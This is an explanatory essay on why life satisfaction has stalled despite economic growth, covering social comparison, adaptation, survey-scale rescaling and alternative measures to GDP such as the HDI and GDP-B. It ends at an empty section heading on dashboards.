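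However, Card and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Kuhn and others, who found that people did not become less happy when their neighbours won the lottery. This is fairly direct evidence against the comparison account, since the neighbours became richer by chance while everyone else's income stayed the same. Perhaps people mind a neighbour's luck less than a neighbour's salary, because the salary could reflect on their own abilities. It seems clear that people compare their pay with others', at least at work. It is much less clear that comparison cancels most of the benefit of growth, because only Luttmer's study, of those discussed here, estimates both effects together, and its estimates are imprecise.

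### Getting used to more money

People may also compare their income with what they used to have. Psychologists call getting used to new circumstances "hedonic adaptation". According to set-point theory, the strong version of this idea, people return quickly and completely to their usual level of satisfaction after almost any change.

Complete adaptation would produce a stall even if nobody compared their income with their neighbours'. Suppose people judge their income against what they earned five years ago. In an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, everyone always has about 16 per cent more than that, which adds 0.06 points to their satisfaction at a gradient of 0.4. This gain does not accumulate, so after 50 years of growth people are only 0.06 points more satisfied than they would be in an economy that had never grown, and they lose that within five years if growth stops. Faster growth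 would make people slightly more satisfied, but it would not make their satisfaction keep rising.

Adaptation alone does not explain why the rich are more satisfied than the poor at any given time. Easterlin and O'Connor point out that if it did, the rich would have to keep receiving more good surprises than the poor, and income inequality would have to grow without end. They therefore treat adaptation as an addition to social comparison.

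Complete adaptation also implies that people who became richer long ago should be no more satisfied than anyone else. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a major draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players, and the difference persisted for more than a decade with no sign of fading.

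Lindqvist and colleagues also asked how happy people were and measured their mental health. The mental-health index covers matters such as anxiety, sleep and concentration, according to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from Stockholm University's institute for social research. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction. Winners of large prizes apparently stay content with their finances for many years, which seems to explain much of the lasting gain in life satisfaction.

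The winners' lasting satisfaction is strong evidence against complete adaptation of life satisfaction, although some adaptation could still have happened in the first five years, before the earliest interviews. The study does not count against social comparison, because lottery winners become richer than their neighbours and stay that way. Easterlin and O'Connor similarly argue that if everyone won, no one would be happier. The winners' satisfaction might come from what the money buys or from having more than others, and a lottery study cannot separate the two.

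### Why recessions hurt more than booms help

Life satisfaction drops in recessions, which contradicts the social comparison explanation. If satisfaction depended on relative income, it would stay the same when everyone's income fell together, because relative positions wouldn't change.

Easterlin and O'Connor reply that people compare their income with what others earn during a boom, but with their own previous peak during a slump. This is partly because they took on mortgages and other commitments when they could afford them, and they still have to meet these even if their neighbours are struggling too. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. Easterlin and O'Connor cite research by Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues, who found that the short-run link between income and happiness comes mainly from contractions.

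If slumps did lasting damage, this asymmetry could produce a stall by itself. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in income adds 0.004 points to life satisfaction and a 1 per cent fall subtracts 0.012. After eight years of 3 per cent growth and two years of 4 per cent decline, income is about 17 per cent higher and satisfaction is unchanged. The factor of three is invented, and Easterlin and O'Connor think that satisfaction recovers fully once income does. Comparing countries with the same average growth could help show whether the damage lasts. If it does, satisfaction should rise more in the countries that grew steadily than in those that had booms and slumps.

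An account that lets the reference income change with the state of the economy can fit almost any pattern after the fact, but the role of debt can be tested separately. If fixed commitments explain the switch, people without a mortgage or high rent should lose less satisfaction than people with these commitments when their incomes fall by the same amount. If both groups lost equally, that part of the explanation would be wrong.

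Job losses, the obvious alternative explanation, account for little by themselves because they affect too few people. Oparina and colleagues estimate that unemployment lowers a person's life satisfaction by 0.45 points, so if the unemployment rate rose by five percentage points, the newly unemployed would lower the national average by only about 0.02 points. For the average to fall noticeably, many people who keep their jobs must also become less satisfied, perhaps because they fear losing them.

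### Lost trust and rising inequality

Comparison and adaptation concern how people judge their incomes, but growth could also make other parts of life worse. According to O'Connor's review, Easterlin and Laura Angelescu emphasised congestion, pollution and declining food quality, while Stefano Bartolini and colleagues emphasised a decline in social capital, which is people's trust in one another and the relationships they can draw on.

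Mikucka, Sarracino and Dubrow studied 46 countries between 1981 and 2012 to see when growth and satisfaction rise together. As O'Connor summarises their results, this was more likely where income inequality was stable or falling and where social capital held up or improved. Oishi and Kesebir similarly found that growth did not improve happiness where inequality increased. The idea for trust can be written as an extra term in the trend equation:

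trend in satisfaction = a + β × growth + γ × (growth × change in trust)

Here β is the effect of growth on satisfaction when trust is steady. If γ is positive, that effect is larger where trust is rising and smaller where it is falling. The average effect could then be near zero even if growth raises satisfaction in some countries and lowers it in others.

However, this finding does not by itself show that growth reduces trust. Growth might destroy trust, for example by making people move away from friends and family for work. Trust might instead decline for unrelated reasons, such as a corrupt government, and lower satisfaction whether or not the economy grew. Or growth might raise satisfaction more in trusting societies because they spend the proceeds on things that benefit most people. Only under the first explanation would a country have to give up some trust to get more growth. O'Connor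 cites a 2025 study by Sarracino and Slater, who found that growth reduced social trust in countries with high income inequality. That supports the first explanation, but only for unequal countries.

The inequality result is also ambiguous. Social comparison already predicts it, so it is not necessarily evidence for a separate mechanism. When only Anna's pay doubled, total income rose by half, yet average satisfaction fell slightly because Ben lost more than Anna gained. Growth that goes mostly to people at the top could therefore lower average satisfaction by raising the income that everyone else compares themselves with. Such growth might also make people trust each other less or feel that society is unfair, and Easterlin and O'Connor cite work on both.

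It would count against the trust account if satisfaction rose just as much with growth in countries where trust is collapsing as in countries where it is stable. If trust declined no faster in fast-growing countries than in slow-growing ones with similar inequality, that would count against the claim that growth causes the decline in trust.

### Spending to replace what growth has damaged

Bartolini, Sarracino and others go further and argue that the damage from growth can itself raise GDP, which they call defensive growth. Suppose people in a town swim in the river for free until a new factory pollutes it. If 10,000 households then each pay $300 a year to use a swimming pool, spending on pools rises by $3 million a year, but people swim about as much as before. Something similar may happen when people who no longer trust their neighbours buy alarms, or when people with little time for friends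 pay for entertainment at home.

The theory can explain a rise in total GDP only if people work and earn more to afford the substitutes. A family that pays for the pool by eating out less changes what it buys but doesn't raise total GDP. Longer hours then leave less time for friends and family, and extra production causes more pollution, so people have still more to replace. In such a cycle, GDP rises partly because people's lives are getting worse. Kuznets had a similar worry about "regrettable necessities", but here the economy keeps creating new ones.

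O'Connor reports some recent support. The 2025 result on trust is some evidence that growth can do damage, and two 2026 studies by Slater and Sarracino found that inequality, distrust and pollution go together with higher consumption. These findings don't establish how much of today's growth is defensive. The link with consumption could also run the other way, since people who consume more cause more pollution.

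The theory would be weaker if people facing worse air or lower trust spent more on substitutes but no more in total, or if they worked no longer than similar people elsewhere. Even if the cycle exists, it might be small. Showing that it explains much of the stall in life satisfaction would require comparing total spending on substitutes with total growth.

### China, job security and the safety net

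China is probably the most striking case. Income per person more than quadrupled between 1990 and 2010. At a gradient of 0.4, a fourfold rise alone should have added 0.55 points of satisfaction, but satisfaction fell during the 1990s and later recovered. Easterlin and O'Connor describe satisfaction on the World Values Survey as flat or declining from 1990 to 2018. The large gains that Helliwell and colleagues report for China come from the Gallup ladder and begin only in 2006–2010, after the low point.

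Easterlin and his co-authors argue that satisfaction fell, despite rapid growth in output, because employment collapsed in the 1990s and people lost much of the social protection they had relied on. Satisfaction began to rise once the government adopted policies to improve employment and the safety net.

The contrast with Eastern Europe strengthens the case that lost security made people in China less satisfied. In Eastern Europe, jobs, benefits and incomes collapsed together, so it is hard to tell whether lost income or lost security lowered satisfaction. In China, satisfaction fell even though incomes rose, which points towards security, or at least towards something other than average income. As in a recession, the newly unemployed can explain little of the fall directly. Even if unemployment had risen by ten percentage points, their lower satisfaction would have reduced the national average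 by less than 0.05. The main effect must have come through people who feared for their jobs, or who could no longer count on a pension or medical care.

But Bartolini and Sarracino studied the same boom in China and emphasised declining social capital. Comparison could also have contributed, if most people saw a minority getting rich much faster than they were. These changes all happened in one country during the same years, so we cannot separate their effects using the U-shaped curve in life satisfaction. The timing of the recovery helps a little, because it followed the new policies, but many other things were changing in China at the time.

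Easterlin wrote that "full employment and safety net policies do increase happiness". He also argued that comparison and adaptation, which limit the benefits of income, are weaker for family and health than for money. A worker's unemployment insurance does not become less useful when a neighbour gets it too. If a safety net mainly protects health and family life, its benefits should last longer than those of a general pay rise.

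Japan is a second case. Its economy grew rapidly in the 1980s while satisfaction was fairly stable. Growth then slowed in the 1990s and 2000s, and satisfaction began to improve. Sarracino and colleagues attribute the improvement to an expansion of the social safety net. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that growth is the main influence on satisfaction, but it does not prove that the safety net was responsible, since other causes could have acted over two or three decades. O'Connor also cites a 2022 study of happiness trends in Europe, co-written with Easterlin, as further support for safety-net policies but not for full employment, so the full-employment half of Easterlin's answer seems to have less evidence behind it.

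The main remaining disagreement is over how these policies relate to growth. Governments pay for pensions, health care and unemployment benefits out of taxes, and richer countries can collect more of them, so growth might raise satisfaction indirectly in countries that spend the money this way. Easterlin and O'Connor believe that these policies can increase happiness even at fairly low levels of GDP per person. If so, poor countries need not become rich first, and governments should not assume that growth will raise happiness without such policies.

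Governments sometimes introduce a benefit in some regions before others, and comparing those regions would test Easterlin's answer better than the history of one country. His answer would look doubtful if satisfaction rose no more in the regions that received the benefit first, or if countries that cut their safety nets did as well over the following decade as similar countries that kept them. The opposite results, especially in poor countries with little growth, would be much stronger evidence for it than China or Japan can provide.

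## Whether people's use of the survey scale has changed

Explanations based on comparison, adaptation or the side effects of growth all assume that someone who answered 7 in 1990 was about as satisfied as someone who answered 7 in 2020. But the second person may have been more satisfied, and answered 7 only because people had come to use 8 for a higher level of satisfaction. In that case, growth improved lives without raising the survey scores.

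Suppose a woman moves from a small town to a city full of excellent restaurants. On a visit home, she rates her old favourite 6 out of 10, down from 8. She may enjoy the food less now that she is used to better, or she may enjoy it as much as ever but save her 8s for places she has found since. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) make the same distinction for life satisfaction. Rising aspirations may make people less satisfied than they would otherwise be, which is adaptation, or change only the number they report, which is rescaling.

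### A scale that can shift and stretch

Latent life satisfaction is how satisfied a person is, as distinct from the number he or she reports. Prati and Senik connect the two with a simple equation:

reported satisfaction = (latent satisfaction − k) / d

The shift, k, is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up since the first survey. The stretch, d, is the distance between the worst and the best possible life, as a multiple of that distance at the first survey. At the first survey k is 0 and d is 1, so the reported and latent scores are equal by definition. If k later rises to 2, someone with a latent score of 8 reports 6. If d rises to 1.1 instead, the same person reports about 7.3.

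A very small change in how people use the scale would be enough to explain the stall in rich countries. A shift of 0.23 points over three decades would hide the whole gain that seems to be missing in the 23 developed countries.

Researchers cannot estimate k or d from current ratings alone. But some surveys also ask people how satisfied they were one or five years ago, and people presumably answer on the scale they use today. Suppose people report an average of 7 in two successive years, but in the second year they rate the first at only 6.5. On the new scale, they have gained half a point. If the scale has only shifted, latent satisfaction has risen from 7 to 7 + (7 − 6.5) = 7.5. If it has only stretched, latent satisfaction has risen to 7 × 7/6.5, or about 7.54. Prati and Senik calculate each case separately because the averages are not enough to estimate a shift and a stretch together.

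People may also misremember how satisfied they were. In January 2024 Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to place their lives on the Cantril ladder, and two weeks later asked them where they had stood two weeks before. The remembered scores were on average 0.12 points lower than the original ones. People's lives and their use of the scale should hardly change in two weeks, so Prati and Senik treat this difference as memory error and add 0.12 to every remembered score. This correction raises latent satisfaction in the example to about 7.4.

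This correction assumes that the average error is the same over two weeks as over five years. Prati and Senik tested the assumption using income, because £2,000 a month means the same thing whenever someone reports it. In March 2025 they asked 557 people in Britain what they had earned one and two years earlier, and compared the answers with what the same people had reported at the time. The average error was about the same for both years.

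### American satisfaction from 1959 to 2008

Between 1959 and 2008, a series of American surveys asked people to rate their present life and their life five years earlier on the Cantril ladder. Prati and Senik group these surveys into ten five-year periods, four of which appear below.

| Period | Reported now | Remembered from five years earlier | Latent, if the scale only shifted | Latent, if the scale only stretched | Real GDP per person |
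|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | 6.59 | 5.91 | 6.59 | 6.59 | $18,562 |
| 1974–78 | 6.56 | 5.55 | 9.02 | 9.75 | $27,540 |
| 1989–93 | 6.49 | 6.07 | 10.45 | 12.23 | $37,507 |
| 2004–08 | 7.11 | 6.57 | 12.68 | 17.21 | $50,770 |

Reported satisfaction rose by about half a point, but the increases came when the data switched between surveys, and Prati and Senik see no clear trend within any of the three. In their corrected series, latent satisfaction rose by 6.1 points if the scale only shifted and by 10.6 if it only stretched, so it roughly doubled or more, while GDP per person multiplied by 2.7.

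These gains are too large to believe. They imply that the average American in 2008 was well above 10, the best life that Americans in 1959 thought possible for themselves. Even the smaller gain is 15 times the 0.4 points that the gradient between individuals implies. Better health and schooling presumably helped too, but it is hard to see how they could account for the rest. Prati and Senik do not take the figures literally either. They think adaptation and rescaling both happen, so the true trend probably lies between the reported series and the corrected one.

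The size of the real gain depends mainly on how accurately people remember their past satisfaction. If the scale only shifts, the gain over each five-year step is the present score minus the remembered score, less 0.12 for the memory error found over two weeks. The present score exceeds the remembered one by an average of 0.80 points over the nine steps, so if people underrate their lives of five years ago by that much on average, latent satisfaction did not rise at all. That error would be less than seven times the two-week error, over an interval 130 times as long. Prati and Senik still found a rise with corrections of up to 0.6, but at 0.6 the gain calculated for a pure shift falls from 6.1 points to 1.8.

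The error is likely to be larger over five years, because people like to think that they are making progress and two weeks is too short for much progress. The income experiment does not rule this out, since it compared only one year with two, and a salary is easier to remember accurately than a feeling. Easterlin suggested that error also arises because people judge their past circumstances by their present aspirations. Someone who remembers living in a cramped flat may conclude that they were less satisfied then, even if the flat seemed fine at the time. Remembered satisfaction would then rise with income even if latent satisfaction never changed.

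A German survey gives Prati and Senik some support. In 2022, respondents rated their lives in 2017, 2018 and 2019 between 0.3 and 0.45 points lower than Germans had rated their lives at the time. The gap was no larger for 2017 than for 2019, as it should have been if memory error grew steadily with time. But the gap was about three times the assumed 0.12, and it is unclear how much of it was due to rescaling.

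### Lockdowns and the war in Ukraine

Remembered scores can also make the past look better. In Ukraine, the average life evaluation on the ladder was 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, after the Russian invasion. But when Ukrainians in 2023 rated their lives five years earlier, the average was 6.56. By Prati and Senik's method, latent satisfaction fell by 1.4 points if the scale only shrank and by 2.0 points if it only shifted down.

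This is probably their best evidence that reported satisfaction can miss a large change. Ukrainians seem far more likely to have lowered their standard for a good life than to have stayed as satisfied as they were before the invasion. The size of the fall is less certain, because the two surveys interviewed different people and many Ukrainians had left the country by the second. Those who stayed may also have idealised the years before the war.

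The pandemic results are weaker. Germans reported slightly higher satisfaction in 2020 (7.69) than in 2019 (7.61), but in 2022 they rated 2020 at only 6.58. After correction, latent satisfaction fell by about 0.6 points. Prati and Senik note that major anxiety and depressive disorders rose by about 25 per cent worldwide during the pandemic, which makes some fall in satisfaction plausible.

In France, where the survey asked about the previous year throughout the pandemic, the corrected series falls by only about 0.1 points in 2020. In December 2020 the French rated the current year and the previous one equally, at 6.72, so the fall comes entirely from subtracting the memory correction of 0.12. A year later they rated 2020 at 5.96. People seem to have judged the lockdown year much more harshly in hindsight than at the time.

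The French series also suggests that the method overcorrects. Reported satisfaction was 6.52 in both 2016 and 2023, yet the corrected series rises by about 0.8 points. Judging by the difference in satisfaction between richer and poorer individuals, a person would have to become about seven times as rich to gain that much.

### Trying to tell the two accounts apart

Adaptation and rescaling would produce the same reported scores, and Prati and Senik accept that their data cannot distinguish between them. But they check whether the corrected scores match other facts about people's lives. Among 990 people in a British panel, events such as a new job or a new debt explained about 3 per cent of the variation in changes in reported satisfaction, and 10 to 11 per cent once the scores were corrected. In a larger German panel from the 1980s the improvement was smaller, from 1.1 per cent to between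 1.5 and 2.2 per cent.

This would also happen if Easterlin were right about memory. Someone who has just found work will probably rate last year's unemployment harshly, whether or not it felt so bad at the time. The corrected change also compares two answers from the same interview, which removes some of the noise in comparing answers given a year apart. When Prati and Senik assume no stretch, it measures almost the same thing as a direct question about whether people are more satisfied than a year ago. It therefore isn't surprising that corrected changes correlate better with answers to that question (0.53 to 0.60) than reported changes do (0.34).

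The correction can reverse a result. In the German panel, having a child was associated with a 0.15-point fall in reported satisfaction, but with a 0.20-point rise after correcting for a stretch in the scale. If the memory error is 0.24 instead of 0.12, the rise shrinks to 0.08 and is no longer statistically significant.

Prati and Senik also asked Americans directly whether their scales had changed. Of 1,627 people, 42 per cent thought their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, 38 per cent that it had stayed the same and 20 per cent that it had fallen. About half said their idea of the worst possible life had not changed. This shows that people's standards change, which both accounts already assume. The accounts disagree about whether higher standards make people feel worse.

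Asking people in different years to rate the same described life would have the same limitation. If they rated it lower in the later year, their standards must have risen, but the ratings wouldn't show whether they had become harder to satisfy. Evidence from outside the scale is more useful. If rescaling explains the stall, then as the economy grows people should sleep better, feel less anxious and quarrel less, even while reported satisfaction stays flat. Luttmer found that people with richer neighbours quarrel more about money, which is evidence against that explanation.

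### Whether the steps on the scale are equal

Even if nobody's scale had changed, averaging the answers would assume that each step is worth the same. Nothing in the survey guarantees that the difference between a 3 and a 4 equals the difference between an 8 and a 9. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this makes rankings of average happiness unreliable. Here is an invented example with three possible answers:

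| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 0, 1, 2 | Average if scored 0, 1.5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Second year | 10% | 65% | 25% | 1.15 | 1.48 |

Average happiness falls if each step up the scale counts equally, but rises if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" counts three times as much as the next one. Both scorings keep the answers in the right order, and the survey doesn't show which is correct.

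If one year had both fewer people at the bottom of the scale and more at the top, no rescoring could reverse the ranking. Bond and Lang's objection applies even then, because people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. Without assumptions about those differences, a ranking is secure only under extreme conditions, including nobody in the happier group choosing the lowest answer and nobody in the other group choosing the highest.

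Researchers usually assume instead that happiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, within each group. In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) show that this secures the ranking only if the groups have exactly the same spread. If they do not, stretching one end of the scale can reverse it. When the lower end is stretched, a group's average becomes:

average = −exp(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

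Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation under the normal assumption. A larger c stretches the lower end more. A wider spread now lowers the average because it puts more people among the very unhappy.

This matters for the Easterlin paradox. In the US General Social Survey from 1973 to 2006, Bond and Lang find that average happiness fell slightly as national income rose, but its spread also narrowed. If c, which stretches the lower end of the scale, exceeds about 0.68, the narrowing outweighs the fall and average happiness rises with income. The positive link becomes statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only when c reaches 2.25. Whether Americans became happier on average therefore depends partly on how much worse it is to be miserable than discontented.

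### How people use the scale in practice

A ranking that could be reversed in principle may still be safe if reversing it requires an absurd scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure how far a scale departs from equal steps:

C = standard deviation of the step sizes / largest possible standard deviation

C measures how unequal the steps between points on the scale are, from 0 when they are all equal to 1 when a single step covers the whole range. In a survey, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain placed the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line to show how they had understood a question on life satisfaction. Among the 883 who passed the attention and comprehension checks, C averaged 0.17 after adjustments. About 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few people had a C above 0.5.

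Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures mild, but they are larger than the word may suggest. On a scale from 0 to 10, C would be 0.2 if half the steps were worth 1.6 points each and the other half 0.4. People departed from equal steps in different ways, and these differences had little to do with age, sex or income, so the departures should partly cancel out in a national average.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-estimated over 40,000 coefficients from more than 80 published papers, including 28,522 coefficients on wellbeing. About 60 per cent of the wellbeing coefficients could change sign under some scoring that kept the answers in order, but only about 25 per cent could do so under a plausible scoring, with a C below 0.2. Among the main results that were originally significant at the 5 per cent level, almost none could change sign under a plausible scoring.

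This is a good defence of the finding that richer people are more satisfied than poorer people in the same country. In Gallup data on 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur find a gradient of 0.40 points per log unit of income, and no scoring that keeps the answers in order makes it negative. To address the worry about differences between people who choose the same answer, they also let people respond on a continuous scale instead of choosing a whole number, and the coefficients were nearly identical.

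The sizes of effects are much less certain. If the steps on the scale are equal, the American data imply that someone on $54,000 a year would need about $226,000 more to make up for being unemployed. With a C of up to 0.2, the amount could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Governments that use satisfaction surveys to put a price on benefits should treat such figures as rough estimates.

The defence is also weaker for the Easterlin paradox, which rests on a slope close to zero. Kaiser and Lepinteur find that about 30 per cent of the main results that were originally insignificant could become significant under plausible scorings. More importantly, they study whether the steps between points on the scale are equal, not whether a 7 means the same in different decades. The steps could be equal in every year and the scale could still shift upwards over time.

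Differences in how people use the scale matter less for trends than for comparisons between groups. Someone who never answers above 8 lowers the national average by a similar amount every year, so the trend is unaffected unless the share of such people changes. But if men report higher happiness than women, they may be happier or may just have lower standards for calling themselves happy. Bond and Lang point out that a survey with only three possible answers cannot distinguish between these explanations. Where surveys offered more answers, Bond and Lang could test whether groups used the scale in the same way. They rejected this every time, though their tests assume that happiness has a normal or log-normal distribution.

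### What the ladder makes people think about

The wording of the question can also affect what people are rating. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) compared the standard ladder question with versions that dropped the ladder or changed the descriptions of its ends. The standard version made people think more about power and wealth. Its scores were also more closely related to where people placed themselves in society, with a standardised coefficient of 0.54, compared with 0.43 without the ladder and 0.31 for a question about happiness.

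This supports O'Connor's suggestion that the ladder's wording strengthens its link to GDP. It is also a problem for the corrected American series, which relies on the ladder throughout. If people are partly rating their wealth, they will tend to give themselves a lower score for five years ago simply because they earned less then, and the correction will turn that difference into a gain in latent satisfaction. The French and German surveys use a life satisfaction question that doesn't mention a ladder, but their remembered scores cover only a few years.

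## Indicators proposed to supplement or replace GDP

GDP per person is a weak guide to how well people's lives go, and life satisfaction scores may miss real changes, so economists have looked for better measures. Their proposals differ mainly in how they combine information. A government can merge several measures into one number, adjust GDP for what it leaves out, publish many indicators side by side, or judge each policy by its effect on life satisfaction.

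### The Human Development Index and its weights

The best-known rival to GDP is probably the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It is a headline indicator, meaning a single number that combines several dimensions of progress, in this case health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the steps. Each dimension has a minimum and a maximum, which turn a country's figures into indices between 0 and 1:

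health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

education = average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (mean years of schooling / 15)

income = ln(income per person / 100) / ln(75,000 / 100)

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

In the Human Development Index (HDI), expected years of schooling are the years a child starting school can expect to receive, and mean years are those that adults have completed. Because the formula multiplies the three indices, a very low score in one dimension lowers the result more than it would in a simple average. The HDI uses the logarithm of income per person and ignores any income above $75,000. Further growth in Norway or Singapore, which have passed that ceiling, therefore does not directly raise their HDI.

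The cube root gives the three dimensions equal weight, and that choice can affect rankings. The table uses the 2023 figures for Kazakhstan and Costa Rica from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025).

| | Kazakhstan | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 74.4 | 80.8 |
| Expected / mean years of schooling | 14.0 / 12.5 | 16.3 / 8.8 |
| Income per person | $30,989 | $23,417 |
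| Health, education and income indices | 0.837, 0.806, 0.866 | 0.935, 0.746, 0.824 |
| HDI with equal weights | 0.836 | 0.832 |
| HDI with half the weight on health | 0.836 | 0.856 |

With equal weights, Kazakhstan is narrowly ahead of Costa Rica. The published scores, which UNDP calculates from unrounded data, are 0.837 and 0.833 respectively. If health gets half the weight and the other two a quarter each, Costa Rica moves well ahead. The order changes once the weight on health passes about 36 per cent, and it is hard to think of a reason to prefer 33 per cent to 37 per cent.

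The HDI's equal weights also imply a monetary value for an extra year of life expectancy that nobody chose. In Kazakhstan, one more year raises the HDI by the same amount as an 11 per cent rise in income, or about $3,400 per person a year. In Benin, where life expectancy is 60.8 years and income is $3,806 per person, the equivalent is about $360. A government that set out to maximise its HDI would trade income against life expectancy at these rates, whether or not its citizens agreed with them.

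The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary", and reviews the alternatives. Statisticians can derive weights from patterns in the data, but this only makes the value judgement harder to see. Experts or the public can choose the weights, but the result then depends on who takes part and how the organisers frame the question. Researchers can also estimate what people themselves value, for instance by measuring how strongly health and income are each correlated with life satisfaction. This last option is attractive, but any problems with the satisfaction scale then affect the weights.

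### Converting lives into consumption

In *Beyond GDP?* (2010, revised 2015), Jones and Klenow avoid arbitrary weights by using the standard economic theory of choice under uncertainty. They imagine someone who will live a whole life as a random person in a country, not knowing whether they will be rich or poor, work long hours or die young. They then multiply American consumption by a factor, λ, chosen to make a random life in the United States as attractive as one in the other country. λ is the other country's welfare relative to the American level. If λ is 0.5, living there is as good as living in the United States on half of American consumption.

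In the simplest version of their model:

ln λ = u × (e − e_US) / e_US + ln(c / c_US) + (v − v_US) − ½(σ² − σ²_US)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure and σ² is the variance of log consumption, a measure of inequality. The value of a year of life in the country, u, is a constant plus ln c + v − ½σ². Inequality lowers welfare because an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. Jones and Klenow set the constant so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, in line with other research.

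French GDP per person was only 67 per cent of the American level, but Jones and Klenow put French welfare at 92 per cent after allowing for longer lives, more leisure and less inequality. Life expectancy was 80.1 years in France and 77.4 in the United States, a difference of 3.5 per cent. With these assumptions, u is about 4.3 for France, so longer life adds about 0.15 to ln λ, equivalent to 16 per cent more consumption. The French also worked 535 hours a year per person, including children and pensioners, while Americans worked 877.

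The table gives some of their other results. The last column shows how much life expectancy contributes to the gap between welfare and income, in log units, so −0.50 means a loss of about 40 per cent.

| Country and survey year | Income (US = 100) | Welfare (US = 100) | Life expectancy | Contribution of life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2005 | 75.2 | 96.6 | 78.7 | 0.09 |
| France, 2005 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 0.16 |
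| Russia, 2007 | 37.0 | 20.7 | 67.1 | −0.50 |
| South Africa, 1993 | 16.0 | 7.4 | 60.9 | −0.56 |
| China, 2004 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 71.7 | −0.17 |
| Malawi, 2004 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 50.4 | −0.39 |

Across the 13 countries with detailed survey data, welfare and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98, which mostly reflects the large income differences between countries. The richest country in the sample has more than 64 times the income of the poorest, so a typical deviation of 35 per cent between welfare and income hardly affects the correlation. A deviation that size would still matter a great deal when comparing France with the United States.

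Malawians die ten years younger than South Africans, yet short lives reduce Malawi's welfare by less, because Jones and Klenow value each lost year at the country's own u, which is low where consumption is low. If they value lost years at the American u instead, poor countries fall much further behind. Using theory makes the choice of weights more explicit than in the HDI, where the weights are arbitrary, but does not remove the need to choose.

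Jones and Klenow also estimate that welfare grew by an average of 3.1 per cent a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, compared with 2.1 per cent for income, largely because people lived longer. This makes the flat satisfaction scores in rich countries more puzzling. If people gained more than GDP measures, their ratings should have risen by more.

But Jones and Klenow's formula cannot show whether growth makes lives better, because it assumes that growth does. The term ln c rises with consumption regardless of how much the neighbours consume or how used to it people are, so the formula does not account for comparison or adaptation. Jones and Klenow also apply one set of preferences to everyone, and they leave out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. Their measure is better than GDP for comparing how much countries have of the things economists think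 people want, but it does not measure whether having those things makes people more satisfied.

### Putting a value on free digital services

A different approach keeps GDP and tries to add what it misses, above all free online services. GDP can fall when a free online encyclopedia replaces a paid one. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) propose a companion measure in which the B stands for benefits. They estimate what a free service is worth by offering people money to go without it, in experiments where the choices have real consequences.

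"GDP-B: Accounting for the Value of New and Free Goods" estimates that counting Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US welfare growth from 2004 to 2017. Counting better smartphone cameras would have added about 0.63 points a year, which is large compared with normal growth of around 2 per cent, but the camera estimate comes from a university laboratory in the Netherlands.

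Brynjolfsson and colleagues reject the objection that GDP already includes free services through the advertising that funds them. They answer that advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advertisement, not for how much those people enjoy the service. Many free goods, such as Wikipedia, also carry no advertising. This argument seems right, but correcting GDP is difficult because the market provides no figure for the benefit, so researchers have to ask people how much they value these goods.

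Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues applied the same approach to AI chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026, they asked each of 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under it gives a mean value of $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year.

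The median value was about $11. If every user valued the tools at the median, the total would be about $16 billion. The mean is the right basis for a total, because the benefits to enthusiasts are as real as anyone else's, but a minority of answers heavily influences it. About 12 per cent of people refused even $500, and counting each of them at $500 contributes $60 to the mean, almost half of it. The true figure could be higher, because some of them might have demanded thousands. It could also be much lower, because it is easy to refuse a hypothetical $500, and nobody in this survey lost access or received any money.

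An update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value of generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026. All the growth since March came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treats free content as a barter in which people get entertainment or information in return for their attention to advertising and marketing. This method avoids hypothetical questions and adds 0.22 percentage points a year to real GDP growth between 2022 and 2025, up from 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022.

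These corrections help measure how fast the economy is growing, but they do not explain the stall in life satisfaction, because they raise measured growth and so widen the gap between growth and satisfaction. Their implied effect on satisfaction is also small. A benefit of $172 billion is a little over half a per cent of American GDP, and at a gradient of 0.4, that much extra income would raise average satisfaction by only about 0.002 points.

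A deeper problem with asking what people would accept to give up a service is that a high valuation alone does not show whether the service improves their lives or they find it hard to stop using. A heavy smoker, for example, might want a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbot estimate makes no allowance for "digital addiction" or the loss of expertise.

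### Dashboards and the missing headline number

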